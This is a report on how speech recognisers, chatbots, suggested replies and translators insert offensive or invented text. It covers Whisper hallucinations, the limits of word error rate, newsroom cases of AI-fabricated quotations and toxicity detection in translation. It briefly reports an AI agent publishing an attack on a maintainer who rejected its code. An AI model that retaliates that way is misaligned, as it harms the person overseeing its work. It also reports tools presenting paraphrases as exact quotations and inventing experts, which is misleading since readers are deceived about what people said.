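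The figure of one in ten describes Amazon's service much better than the captions YouTube's viewers saw. In the paper's breakdown by channel, the counts for the 16 words add up to 813 in Amazon's transcripts and only 57 in Google's. Many children would not have seen even those 57, because the YouTube Kids app disables most English captions, though the same videos had captions on the main YouTube site. Both companies may have improved their software since 2022.

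Ramesh and colleagues noticed that the errors often occurred with background music, songs, young children's voices or speakers whose first language was not English. They gave these as examples and did not measure the effect of each one. They also found that Amazon's software, which gives every word a confidence score, gave high scores to many of the false obscenities. Checking only the low-confidence words would have missed them.

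The researchers' attempt to correct the errors showed that ordinary language use can strongly favour an offensive word. They deleted each offensive word and had language models choose a replacement from a list of similar words. The best model restored the right word in about a quarter of cases, but in roughly one case in six its first choice was another offensive word. One model rated "porn" as a more likely ending than "corn" for a sentence beginning "I love". Like the systems that made the original errors, these models had probably learned mainly from text written for adults.

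Some of the videos contained no speech, but the software produced text for them anyway, and some of that text was toxic. So a few of the false words cannot have been misheard speech.

### Text that nobody spoke

The invented recipe about butter and a mixing bowl, described earlier, came from a large test of Whisper by Koenecke and colleagues. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, an archive of speech by people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a control group without it. The 437 participants retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023.

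Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, while correct text stayed the same. The researchers therefore selected segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the person had spoken, then checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent. This was probably an underestimate, because the method missed any invention that Whisper repeated exactly.

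They judged 38 per cent of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful, in three categories that sometimes overlapped:

- Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes about groups of people: 19 per cent.
- False associations, such as invented names, family relationships or illnesses: 13 per cent.
- False authority, such as the language of YouTubers and newsreaders, or links to websites: 8 per cent.

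A speaker retelling a story said that a girl had called her father to rescue little Fluffy from a tree. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added, "The others sat next to her and fondled her." Another speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper continued with a confused passage in which he "killed a number of people". Whisper also ended a cheerful description of a family waving from a truck with an invented remark that it was "extremely barbaric".

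Only about one segment in 400 contains a violent, sexual or stereotyping invention, but an hour of speech contains several hundred segments of this length. Koenecke and colleagues also argue that such passages can damage a speaker's reputation more than mishearings do. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "violins", but can't work out the speaker's real words from a complete, grammatical sentence about fondling.

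Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, education and background. Pauses seem to explain much of it. About 41 per cent of the recording time for people with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15 per cent for the control group, and longer pauses were associated with more invented text. After the researchers allowed for pauses and word count, the link with aphasia itself was weak. If pauses are the cause, the same problem could affect anyone who speaks haltingly, including some people who stammer or are speaking a second language.

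These figures describe the Whisper service in spring 2023. When the researchers retested the 187 faulty segments that December, only 12 still produced invented text, as did one of 250 other segments that had previously been free of it. The researchers found no comparable inventions when they ran the faulty segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the other systems might have failed on different ones.

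Much of the same team repeated the comparison on a larger set of interviews. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, found invented text in at least 0.9 per cent of Whisper's transcripts and in none from the same five competitors. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 involved speakers with aphasia. The transcripts date from October 2023, so they do not show how current services behave.

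### Newer recognisers

More recent tests leave little doubt that other companies' recognisers also invent text. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues' *HALAS* (2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia systems on recordings of companies' calls with investors. Paid annotators found invented text in the output of all seven. The researchers picked clips on which the systems disagreed, so the rates of invented text are much higher than a typical user would experience.

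Transcription systems invent text even more often when a recording contains no speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tests Whisper on silence, music and other sounds. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) uses a different collection of non-speech recordings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about recognising whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, includes a test of newer recognisers on noise alone.

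Two other papers measured rates on real speech. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) compared parliamentary speeches with noisy telephone calls, and *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) covered several standard collections of speech. Their results differ enormously:

| Study | System | Recordings | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
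| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Silence | 62% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Music | 97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Mixed non-speech sounds | 87% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR, Seed-ASR | Noise | 25–29% |
| Barański and colleagues | Seven systems | Difficult clips from investor calls | 21–44% |
| *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* | Qwen-2-Audio, Voxtral | Noisy telephone calls | Up to 20% |
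| *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* | Six recent systems | English speech | About 0.01% |

Much of this range comes from differences in the recordings. Versions of Qwen3-ASR, a Chinese recogniser, invented text for a quarter of the noise clips but for only about one in 7,000 English speech recordings. Zolkepli found a similar pattern when searching real recordings for obvious failures, which appeared in 55 per cent of clips from a noisy collection of YouTube audio, 3 per cent of clips from meetings with distant microphones and 0.05 per cent of clips from parliamentary debates. A company that tests its software only on clean speech could easily miss the problem.

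These rates count invented text of every kind, most of it mundane. In the investor calls, the most common inventions were "you", "thank you" and "okay", and on average ten phrases made up more than half of each system's total. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) listed the phrases Whisper invented most often so that software could remove them, but such a list would not catch a one-off sentence about fondling. A language model that graded the inventions for Barański and colleagues rated more than a quarter of them as severe distortions of meaning for every system. A severe distortion need not be toxic, however, so the share of slurs and sexual remarks among the inventions of newer recognisers is still unclear.

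Whisper's own failures still matter because it is free and covers 99 languages. Zolkepli reports that users download the large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. Developers also use Whisper's transcripts to train other speech recognisers. They usually remove the invented text first, but this leaves the new system with no examples of noise paired with an empty transcript, so it may also invent text.

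### Why recognisers find it hard to produce nothing

At each step, Whisper scores the possible next pieces of text, including an end marker that stops the transcript. For a silent recording, the end marker should score highest at the first step. If a word scores higher, the model has no speech to constrain it and continues with whatever usually follows that word.

Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) examined these scores in *The Null Token Knows*. They found that Whisper's internal calculations clearly distinguished speech from other sounds in their test recordings, and that the scores for the end marker often did too. But an ordinary word still tended to score higher than the marker. Whisper-small, one of the six versions tested, produced text for 96 per cent of the clips without speech. Larger versions were not reliably better.

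Raising the end marker's score is the obvious remedy, but it can delete real speech. When Borodin and colleagues added a fixed amount to the score, the rate of invented text fell from 96 to 24 per cent, but 7 per cent of the genuine speech clips came out blank. A more aggressive change almost eliminated invented text but blanked 68 per cent of the speech. Zolkepli got a better balance by training Whisper on both noise and recordings of people saying the phrases it tends to invent. The rate of invented text on silence fell from 62 to 2 per cent, and the model recognised more of the phrases when people really said them. On real recordings without voices, though, it still produced words almost half the time.

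Transcription software can also insert guesses where speech is unclear. The recordings that Harrington and colleagues used contained 69 passages that none of the three researchers could reliably make out. The software produced words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. Some of its guesses may have been right, but a reader could not tell the guesses from the rest of the transcript.

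### Why the standard accuracy score hides these errors

Developers usually report a recogniser's accuracy as its word error rate. To calculate it, they compare the output with a careful human transcript and count the substitutions ($S$), deletions ($D$) and insertions ($I$). They then divide by the number of words in the human transcript ($N$):

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Word error rate counts every error the same. Harrington and colleagues give the example of a person who says "I was at home". The transcripts "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home" each contain one error in four words, so each scores 25 per cent. The second is harmless, while the third could destroy an alibi.

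Now suppose that a candidate gives a speech of exactly 100 words, and three recognisers transcribe it:

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Knickerbocker" becomes a racial slur | 1 substitution | 1% |
| "A" becomes "the" | 1 substitution | 1% |
| "The" is missing in five places | 5 deletions | 5% |

The first two transcripts have the same word error rate, and the third has one five times as high. Any candidate would prefer the third to the first, but a buyer who compared recognisers by word error rate would choose the one that produced the first.

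A single slur affects the error rate even less in a longer recording. The Delta College forum lasted 92 minutes, which is about 13,800 words at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, so the slur would have added less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the error rate. The best systems on a popular public leaderboard have an average error rate of about 4.4 per cent, according to Harrington and colleagues, and such a small increase would not affect their ranking.

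Invented text can escape notice for the same reason. Barański and colleagues found it in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25 per cent, or one error in 16 words. Very long inventions raise the error rate, but so do harmless repetitions and a series of small mistakes. The error rate can't be calculated for a silent recording, because the formula divides by $N$, which is zero. Test collections that contain only speech therefore leave out the conditions in which recognisers invent the most text.

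The comparison by Mei and colleagues shows how misleading the usual score, word error rate, can be. After they adjusted for differences between speakers and recordings, Whisper had the third-lowest error rate of the six services, but it was the only one in which they found invented text.

Some researchers use scores that compare the meaning of the two transcripts instead of counting words. These scores can penalise a missing "not" more than a missing "the", but Barański and colleagues found that one of them, BERTScore, gave similar values to many transcripts with and without invented text. For slurs and sexual remarks, a simpler addition would be to count offensive words that appear in the output but not in the human transcript, and report that number separately.

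People who produce a transcript by correcting the software's version may hear an obscenity in the recording because they have already read it. Harrington and colleagues cite experiments in which reading a transcript changed what people believed they heard in an unclear recording.

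## How text generators invent quotations and write in a person's name

A transcription program starts from a recording, but a chatbot asked about a politician's remarks may have a whole speech, a few search results, or nothing to work from. In each case it can put quotation marks around its answer. The result can be a fabricated quotation, which is text in quotation marks credited to a person who did not say it.

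Software also drafts messages for people to send under their own names. With suggested replies, predictive keyboards and communication devices, unlike with chatbot summaries, the person usually sees the words first and can refuse them.

### How a paraphrase ends up in quotation marks

Language models can often copy a passage accurately. But they copy as they write everything else, one likely word at a time, so the next word of the source competes with others that would fit just as well. Suppose a model picks the right word 99 times out of 100, and that each choice is independent. Its chance of copying a 43-word quotation perfectly is

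$$0.99^{43} \approx 0.65,$$

so about one such quotation in three would contain a mistake. In practice the choices are not independent, and a single slip can grow into a new sentence.

A text generator predicts quotation marks just as it predicts words. News reports often have them after "he said", so a model summarising someone's views in the style of a news report is likely to produce them. Readers take them to mean the words are exact, but the software doesn't record which words the model copied and which it composed.

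Invented quotations are often sharper than what the person actually said. Summaries drop hedges such as "in my opinion", which makes the speaker sound more certain. Journalists also choose striking remarks to quote, so the quotations in a model's training text are probably livelier than ordinary speech. Users then pick the best line from what the model returns. This explanation is an inference from how the systems work.

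For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and had journalists check the answers. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13 per cent were altered or did not appear in the article. That figure combines small changes of wording with invented quotations, and much stronger assistants have since replaced the ones tested, so it is a poor guide to the current rate.

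### The "turncoats" quotation

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times published an article about how Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had secured a parliamentary majority. It quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of the opposition Conservatives, attacking members of his party who had defected to Carney's Liberals. The article said he had made the remark in a speech in March. On 1 May the newspaper replaced it with a passage from a speech he gave in April. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, prints both versions:

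| | False quotation | Poilievre's real words |
|---|---|---|
| The defectors | "these turncoats", who may not have "any shred of integrity left" | A member who "goes back on the word they made to their constituents" |
| What should happen | They should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow" | Constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out" |
| The Liberals | Voters "sure didn't vote for one" | "dirty backroom Liberal deals by Mark Carney" |
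| How he presents it | As a demand | As "my personal opinion" |

Poilievre's real words were also harsh, since he accused Carney of dirty deals. But the false passage has him insult the defectors themselves and call for them to resign that night, when he had actually proposed a procedure that voters could use to remove a member. A reader could have been misled about his policy as well as his tone.

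The two passages may not correspond exactly, because the newspaper chose the replacement and may not have picked the part of the speech that the AI tool was summarising. The editors also deny less than some reports of the case do. In their note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, they say that Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats "in that speech", which leaves open whether he has used the word elsewhere. People could easily imagine him using it, which made the quotation hard to doubt.

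On 15 April, a reader called Iris questioned the quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre. She was replying to a post on the social network Bluesky by the article's author, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, Canada bureau chief of *The New York Times*. Iris had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark, according to Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The correction came 16 days later. A spokesperson told Cyca that the delay arose because the reporter did not regularly use Bluesky. *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* points out that the false quotation had by then also appeared in print, on page A7, where an online correction could not change it.

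In their note, the editors admitted that the remark was "an A.I.-generated summary of his views about Canadian politics" that the tool had presented as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked it. The spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks, and that the tool had returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations. The reporter could therefore have checked the quotation against the video, but the link probably made the quotation more convincing, because people reasonably assume that a quotation beside a video comes from the video.

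The newspaper would not tell Cyca which tool the reporter used or whether its rules allow AI-generated text in articles if someone checks it. Without the tool's name and the reporter's request, nobody outside the newspaper can repeat the search to see how easily the error occurs.

### A false quotation in a story about AI

Two months earlier, the technology website Ars Technica had made a similar mistake with a written source. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, had rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent. The account then published an article accusing him of "gatekeeping". Shambaugh wrote about this on his blog, and on 13 February 2026 Ars Technica published a story about it with quotations he had never written or said.

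404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes an Ars Technica story that contained AI-fabricated quotations. It falsely quoted Shambaugh as predicting that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". The sentence is fluent, general and a little dull, and it insults nobody. Shambaugh pointed out that the words were not his, and Ars Technica withdrew the story the same day. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, later apologised to him.

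Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the story, took full responsibility. He said he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's blog for his outline. The tool would not process the post because it described harassment, he said in a statement quoted by Tobitt. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". He then failed to check his notes against the blog.

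On this account, Edwards first asked for exact words, but the text then went through a second system, ChatGPT, during a conversation about something else. Between that conversation and his outline, either ChatGPT or Edwards put quotation marks around a paraphrase, though it is unclear which. By the time he used the notes, the paraphrase would have looked the same as any real quotations.

Ars Technica did not comment on the reporter's employment, but Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, confirmed that it had dismissed him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392* classifies the main cause as human and the harm as unintentional. That seems fair but incomplete, because a system that clearly marked its paraphrases would have given a tired reporter a better chance of noticing that they were not quotations.

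### Fifteen posts out of 53

Peter Vandermeersch had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and chief executive of the Irish branch of its owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he started a newsletter about journalism. Menno van den Bos, a journalist writing for NRC, examined 53 posts and found that 15 contained quotations he could not verify. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, reports dozens of false quotations and says seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements.

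In *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch explained that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's notebook tool to summarise reports, then worked from the summaries without returning to the originals. He called the results "irresistible quotes" and said he had often warned colleagues about this same mistake. He had also known for months that some quotations were wrong and had not corrected them. He and Mediahuis agreed to suspend his role as the company's fellow in "Journalism and Society".

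Vandermeersch said he should have presented the false quotations as paraphrases. Emily Bell of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, one of the people misquoted, rejected this in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Vandermeersch had credited quotations to eight people as if they came from a special issue of that magazine, but none of the quotations appeared there, and van den Bos could not find them anywhere else. Bell argued that they could not be paraphrases because there was no original to paraphrase.

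Her objection matters for how editors correct such errors. Removing the quotation marks may be enough if the quotation is a loose version of something the person said, but if they said nothing of the kind, the sentence still misreports them. Vandermeersch's posts may have contained both kinds of quotation, since he wrote that some reflected his own interpretation of people's words.

The quotation attributed to Bell concerned "immersive knowledge", and she thought it foolish. She spent time looking for where she might have said it. Google's AI summary directed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject. People who speak and write in public for a living cannot remember every sentence, so even they may struggle to rule out a quotation attributed to them.

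### Experts who did not exist

In May 2026, the Danish newspaper Berlingske published a false article about a report by the country's economic advisers on protecting drinking water. The article contained invented quotations, passages and people, according to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026).

According to Tobitt, the journalist used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received that article. A person would have asked for it, but the tool wrote a summary anyway and supplied its own experts because the summary needed them. A speech recogniser does much the same when it produces a sentence from a silent recording.

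Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. An outside consultant then checked everything the journalist had published since the start of the year. The consultant found no further errors of this kind, only small mistakes, unrelated to AI, in four articles. The journalist returned to work in June. None of the other three publishers is known to have had an outsider review the journalist's work, though Ars Technica said it had looked through recent articles itself.

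Of these four cases, only the Times's quotation was clearly harmful in content, because it insulted identifiable people in Poilievre's name. Shambaugh's was false but harmless in itself, and Bell's was at worst embarrassing. The accounts of the Berlingske article don't suggest that its experts accused anyone. Because those experts were invented, they had no reputations to damage, but readers may have accepted their advice about drinking water.

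The problem is older than these cases. In 2024 the Cody Enterprise, a newspaper in Wyoming, apologised for false quotations in a new reporter's stories. Fortune (2024) reported that the paper's editor blamed himself for allowing AI to "put words that were never spoken into stories".

### Checking a quotation

The simplest check is to open the original source and search for the exact words, which takes less than a minute for a blog post or a published report. If the words are there, the journalist confirms who said them and reads the surrounding text. If they aren't, the journalist removes the quotation or asks the person. This check would have exposed the false quotation attributed to Shambaugh and those that Vandermeersch took from articles and studies. At Berlingske, it would also have shown that the experts were not in the earlier article.

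Anyone checking a quotation has to search the source itself. A search of the whole web would have found the false quotation attributed to Poilievre in the New York Times, and a chatbot asked to confirm its own answer may only repeat the same words.

Spoken quotations are harder to check, because there may be nothing to search except an automatic transcript. The speech recogniser described earlier made errors in about 10 per cent of its output. If each word has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a genuine 43-word quotation has only about a 1 per cent chance of matching the transcript exactly ($0.9^{43} \approx 0.01$). A journalist who relied on exact matches would reject nearly all genuine quotations of that length. A short phrase is more likely to be transcribed correctly, so it is better to search for something distinctive, such as "turncoats", and then listen to that part of the recording.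 Cyca describes journalists using transcription software in this way, to find the right place in an interview before typing out the words by hand.

Exact searches fail in other cases too:

| Kind of quotation | What goes wrong | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | The words in the article never appear in the source | Find the passage in the original language and have someone who reads it compare the two |
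| Lightly edited | A newspaper has removed an "um", corrected the grammar or cut a clause | Search for several short pieces and read what lies between them |
| Real words, wrong speaker | The search finds a match | Check the name attached to the passage |
| Real words, misleading context | The search finds a match | Read the paragraphs before and after |

Software that checks quotations against a source can accept near matches, but it may then miss a small change that reverses the meaning. If a speaker says "I did not threaten him" in a long answer and the quotation leaves out "not", almost every word still matches.

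The Sacramento Bee came close to attributing a statement to the wrong speaker in April 2026. Its owner, McClatchy, has an AI tool that rewrites articles for different audiences. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), one rewritten article about sexual assault allegations confused the experiences of different women. A McClatchy executive said an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed the new version and missed the problem. Such errors are easy to overlook because every detail in the sentence may be real.

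A program can avoid copying errors by asking a model only where a quotation begins and ends in the source, then copying the text between those points itself. The model might still choose the wrong passage or speaker, but it could not alter the words.

### Rules for attributed material

Each of these publications with a written policy already had a rule that should have prevented the error. The New York Times required any use of generative AI to begin with facts that its journalists had vetted. Berlingske banned AI from writing articles and expected a journalist to process whatever its research tools returned. Ars Technica allowed AI-generated material only if an article labelled it and presented it as a demonstration.

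Ars Technica has since adopted a stricter rule, which Tobitt quotes. Anything the site attributes to a named source must come from the reporter's own work with interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents. Reporters may not use AI to generate, extract or summarise such material. The ban covers direct quotations, paraphrases and descriptions of a person's views.

Including paraphrases makes sense. If a chatbot had summarized Poilievre as wanting defectors to resign at once, the Times could have misreported him without using quotation marks. The ban on extraction is more debatable, because it also excludes a tool that copies passages exactly. But a reporter in a hurry can't easily tell such a tool from one that paraphrases, as Edwards discovered. A plain ban is also easier to remember than a duty to check, though it still depends on reporters obeying it.

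On 12 May the New York Times emailed its freelancers to tell them not to submit anything that AI tools had generated, modified or enhanced. The email did not address the recent error, because the bureau chief who made it was on staff. The newspaper told CJR that the email was unrelated to the error, and the copy Pugliese published in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* describes it as a "periodic reminder". Cyca complained that publications treat freelancers more harshly than senior staff. The Times had stopped working with a freelance reviewer whose AI tool copied from another newspaper's review, but it announced no penalty for its bureau chief. Whether a misquoted person can sue depends on defamation law.

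### When a person accepts the words

A person can also adopt words that software wrote. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published an opinion article in the Wall Street Journal and then confirmed that he had used AI to write it. He said he had rejected some of its suggestions and added, "My name is on the piece. It's my message." The newspaper agreed that the article was his genuine opinion. Critics could object that he should have told readers, but because he had adopted the words as his own, he had little basis for claiming that the software misquoted him.

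While Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter in Cleveland, was on her honeymoon, her newspaper's website published a story under her name that she had not written. The website called this an error and changed the byline to a desk that uses AI tools. Tobitt does not report whether software or a person added her name. Unlike Druckenmiller, Durbin had no choice, because nobody showed her the text.

Suggested replies usually fall on Druckenmiller's side of this line. An email program reads an incoming message, offers a few short answers, and sends nothing until the user selects one. In this report's terms there is no source, because the user has not written anything yet, and the software has to guess what they intend to say.

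Greg Corrado, a Google researcher, wrote in *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) that an early prototype of Google's Smart Reply tended to suggest "I love you" in answer to almost anything. The phrase is very common in email, so it got a high probability even when the incoming message came from a colleague. Google then adjusted for how common each reply was in general. Suppose that "I love you" has a probability of 4 per cent after a message about a meeting and 5 per cent across all messages, while "I'll be there" has 3 per cent and 0.5 per cent. "I'll be there" is less probable after this message, but it is six times as probable as usual, so the adjusted system ranks it higher.

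Google also limited Smart Reply to a fixed list of responses, as Kannan and colleagues explain in *Smart Reply* (2016). A company can remove slurs and obscenities from such a list in advance, but a harmless response can still become offensive in context. In 2017 CNN reported that when a user of Google's messaging app Allo received a gun emoji, one of the replies the app suggested was an emoji of a person in a turban. Neither emoji is offensive by itself, and no word list would have caught the combination. Google apologised and removed the suggestion.

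Systems that complete whole sentences are harder to restrict. In 2018 Reuters reported that a Google researcher had typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and Gmail had offered "Do you want to meet him?" A user who accepted the suggestion without thinking would have appeared to assume that investors are men. Google then blocked suggestions that contained gendered pronouns.

Most unwelcome suggestions are milder than this. In interviews for *"I Can't Reply with That"* (2021), by Robertson and colleagues, email users complained about suggested replies that were too cheerful, clashed with the message, ignored cultural differences or assumed someone's gender. A reply that suited a friend could offend a manager. Companies often judge these systems by how many suggestions people select, which reveals little about how the recipients felt.

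Automatic correction gives the user less choice, because the software changes the word and the change stays unless the user notices and undoes it. In 2012 the Gainesville Times, a newspaper in Georgia, reported that a phone had changed the sender's "gunna" to "gunman" in a text message about being at West Hall, the name of a local school. The message went to a wrong number, the recipient told the police, and schools in the area went into lockdown.

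Whether people blame the sender for a suggested reply seems to depend on whether they know that software may have suggested it. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020), Hohenstein and Jung found that when a conversation with AI suggestions went badly, participants gave the AI some of the responsibility and blamed the other person less. These participants knew about the suggestions, whereas somebody who receives an ordinary email has no reason to divide the blame. But knowing about the software does not always help the sender. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), a later experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, suggested replies made conversations more positive, but people thought less of partners they suspected of using them.

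The choice to accept or reject suggested text is also less free than it looks. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their texts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. The software influenced what they said, but it would be odd to call the result a false quotation, because they had accepted the words and some had apparently come to agree with them.

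### Devices that speak for people with speech disabilities

Refusing a suggestion takes most people a second or two. It can take far longer for someone who cannot speak and types by looking at letters on a screen. Many people with motor neurone disease (also called ALS) communicate this way, and a synthetic voice reads out what they type. Conversation moves on while they are typing, so they may be tempted to accept a suggestion that is only nearly right.

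Cai and colleagues tested a faster typing method in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users with ALS* (2024). The user types mainly the first letters of the words, and a language model expands them into a full sentence, using the conversation so far as context. The two users with ALS in the study entered text 29 to 60 per cent faster than with their usual method.

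Different sentences can share the same initials, so "ihy" could stand for "I hear you" or "I hate you". The earlier conversation will usually favour the right one, but in the middle of an argument it might not. The system shows its guesses and the user picks one, so an unwanted sentence is spoken only if the user misreads it, selects it by accident or settles for it. The listener then hears it in the user's synthetic voice, with no sign of which words the user typed, and the user has to type any explanation with their eyes too.

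In *"The less I type, the better"* (2023), Valencia and colleagues asked 12 people who use communication devices to try software that turned a few words into a longer reply. The participants liked that it could save them time and effort, but they wanted the sentences to sound like them. A reply can be polite and accurate and still sound like somebody else. People who rely on a device for most of their conversation have few other chances to correct that impression.

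For these users, a better safeguard than blocking every offensive word is to leave the full vocabulary available, avoid suggesting insults the user has not begun to type, and let the user quickly withdraw the last sentence. An adult who wants to swear at a friend or report a threat needs offensive words. If a remark seems out of character, the listener can ask whether the person meant it before taking offence.

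## Measuring how often translations add toxic language

The translation errors described earlier became known because somebody noticed them, so they are a poor guide to how often software makes such errors. Researchers estimate the rate by running thousands of harmless sentences through a translation system and counting how many come out with toxic language. They can't read millions of translations in hundreds of languages, so software does most of the counting. Some detectors look for words on a list, and newer ones use a trained model to score each sentence for toxicity.

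### Searching for listed words

Meta's translation project *No Language Left Behind* (2022) compiled lists of toxic terms in 200 languages. Professional translators translated an English list, added common inflected forms, and could suggest about forty more terms with no direct English equivalent. The median list has 143 entries, the shortest 36, and the longest 6,078.

A detector uses the lists in three steps:

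1. It searches the source for any term on the source language's list.
2. It searches the output for any term on the output language's list.
3. It flags the translation if the output contains a listed term and the source does not.

The detector matches whole words, so the last three letters of "bass" do not trigger it. Even so, it makes mistakes in both directions:

| Source | Output | Detector's result | Is that right? |
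|---|---|---|---|
| "Gangly child" in English | *Malparit* ("bastard") in Catalan | Flag | Yes |
| "Good morning" in Arabic | "Attack them" | No flag | No, it misses a false threat |
| *Qué perra más bonita* | "What a pretty bitch" | No flag if *perra* is on the Spanish list | No, it misses an added insult |
| A nurse's reassurance in French | "You should feel nothing but a small prick" | Flag | No, the translation is accurate |

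The lists miss most implied threats and insults, just as they miss "Attack them". *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", which can terrify the listener but contains no word that belongs on a list. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) points out that lists also fail when someone rephrases an insult.

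The detector could miss the error in Marta's comment about the dog for another reason. Because *perra* can also be an insult, a Spanish list could reasonably include it. The detector would then find a listed term in both the original and the translation, and would not flag the translation. It checks only whether both texts contain a listed term, not whether the two terms mean the same thing or whether the first was meant as an insult.

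*No Language Left Behind* reports a test of the lists on online comments, about 14 per cent of which people had labelled as toxic. With the English list, the detector caught 71 per cent of the toxic comments, and 63 per cent of the comments it flagged were toxic. For other languages, the researchers had to machine-translate the comments first. The detector then caught an average of only 23 per cent of the toxic comments across the languages that the system translated reasonably well. Some insults may have disappeared in translation, so the lists may be better than that figure suggests.

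The MuTox researchers found a similar weakness when they tested the lists on transcribed speech in 30 languages. The lists caught more than 80 per cent of profanities but did much worse on hate speech and on violent or bullying language. In English, "stupid" and "fool" caused many false alarms, because the people who labelled the recordings often didn't consider those words toxic.

Researchers kept using the lists despite these problems. *ReSeTOX* (2023), a paper on reducing added toxicity, calls their failure to detect implied toxicity a "huge shortcoming" but still relies on them. The lists cover far more languages than most alternatives, and anyone can see which word caused a flag.

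### Sentences that provoke the error

The choice of test sentences matters as much as the detector. *No Language Left Behind* first used FLORES-200, a set of sentences from Wikipedia and related sites. The detector flagged 0.27 per cent of translations into English and 0.80 per cent out of English. The researchers could not say whether the system added more toxic language when translating out of English or whether the lists for other languages produced more false alarms.

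A later check suggests that false alarms accounted for much of the measured toxicity. For *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà and colleagues had native speakers examine the flagged FLORES-200 translations from English into eight languages. Only five of the 37 flags were correct. A translation system has little occasion to produce an insult when translating an encyclopaedia sentence about a river or a treaty, so a few false alarms can easily outnumber the real errors.

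The researchers therefore turned to HolisticBias, a collection of 472,991 English sentences about people. A program generates them by combining a template such as "I am a ...", a noun such as "parent", and one of nearly 600 descriptions such as "disabled". The descriptions fall into 13 demographic categories, including age, religion, body type and sexual orientation. The sentences can be stilted, but they resemble people's remarks about themselves and others more closely than sentences from an encyclopaedia do.

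None of the English sentences contained a term from the English list, so the researchers counted every listed term in a translation as added. This is a little too strict, because some of the English is hostile without using a listed word. One template begins "I hate", and one description is "trailer trash", for which an insulting translation might be accurate.

### Results for 164 languages

Costa-jussà and colleagues translated all the sentences with a version of NLLB-200, the system from *No Language Left Behind*. They reported results for 164 of its 200 languages. They excluded 27 others, including Hindi, Burmese and Kannada, because the software could not separate words reliably enough to search for them. They excluded seven more because of technical faults in the translations, and Igbo and Pangasinan because the lists for those languages were too inaccurate.

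The share of translations with added toxicity ranged from 0 to 5 per cent, depending on the language. The average was 0.36 per cent, or about one sentence in 280, and all but 13 languages were below 1 per cent. The range stops at 5 per cent partly because the researchers excluded languages above that rate, reasoning that the lists for those languages must be faulty. This was a sensible precaution, but it would also have excluded any language whose true rate was above 5 per cent.

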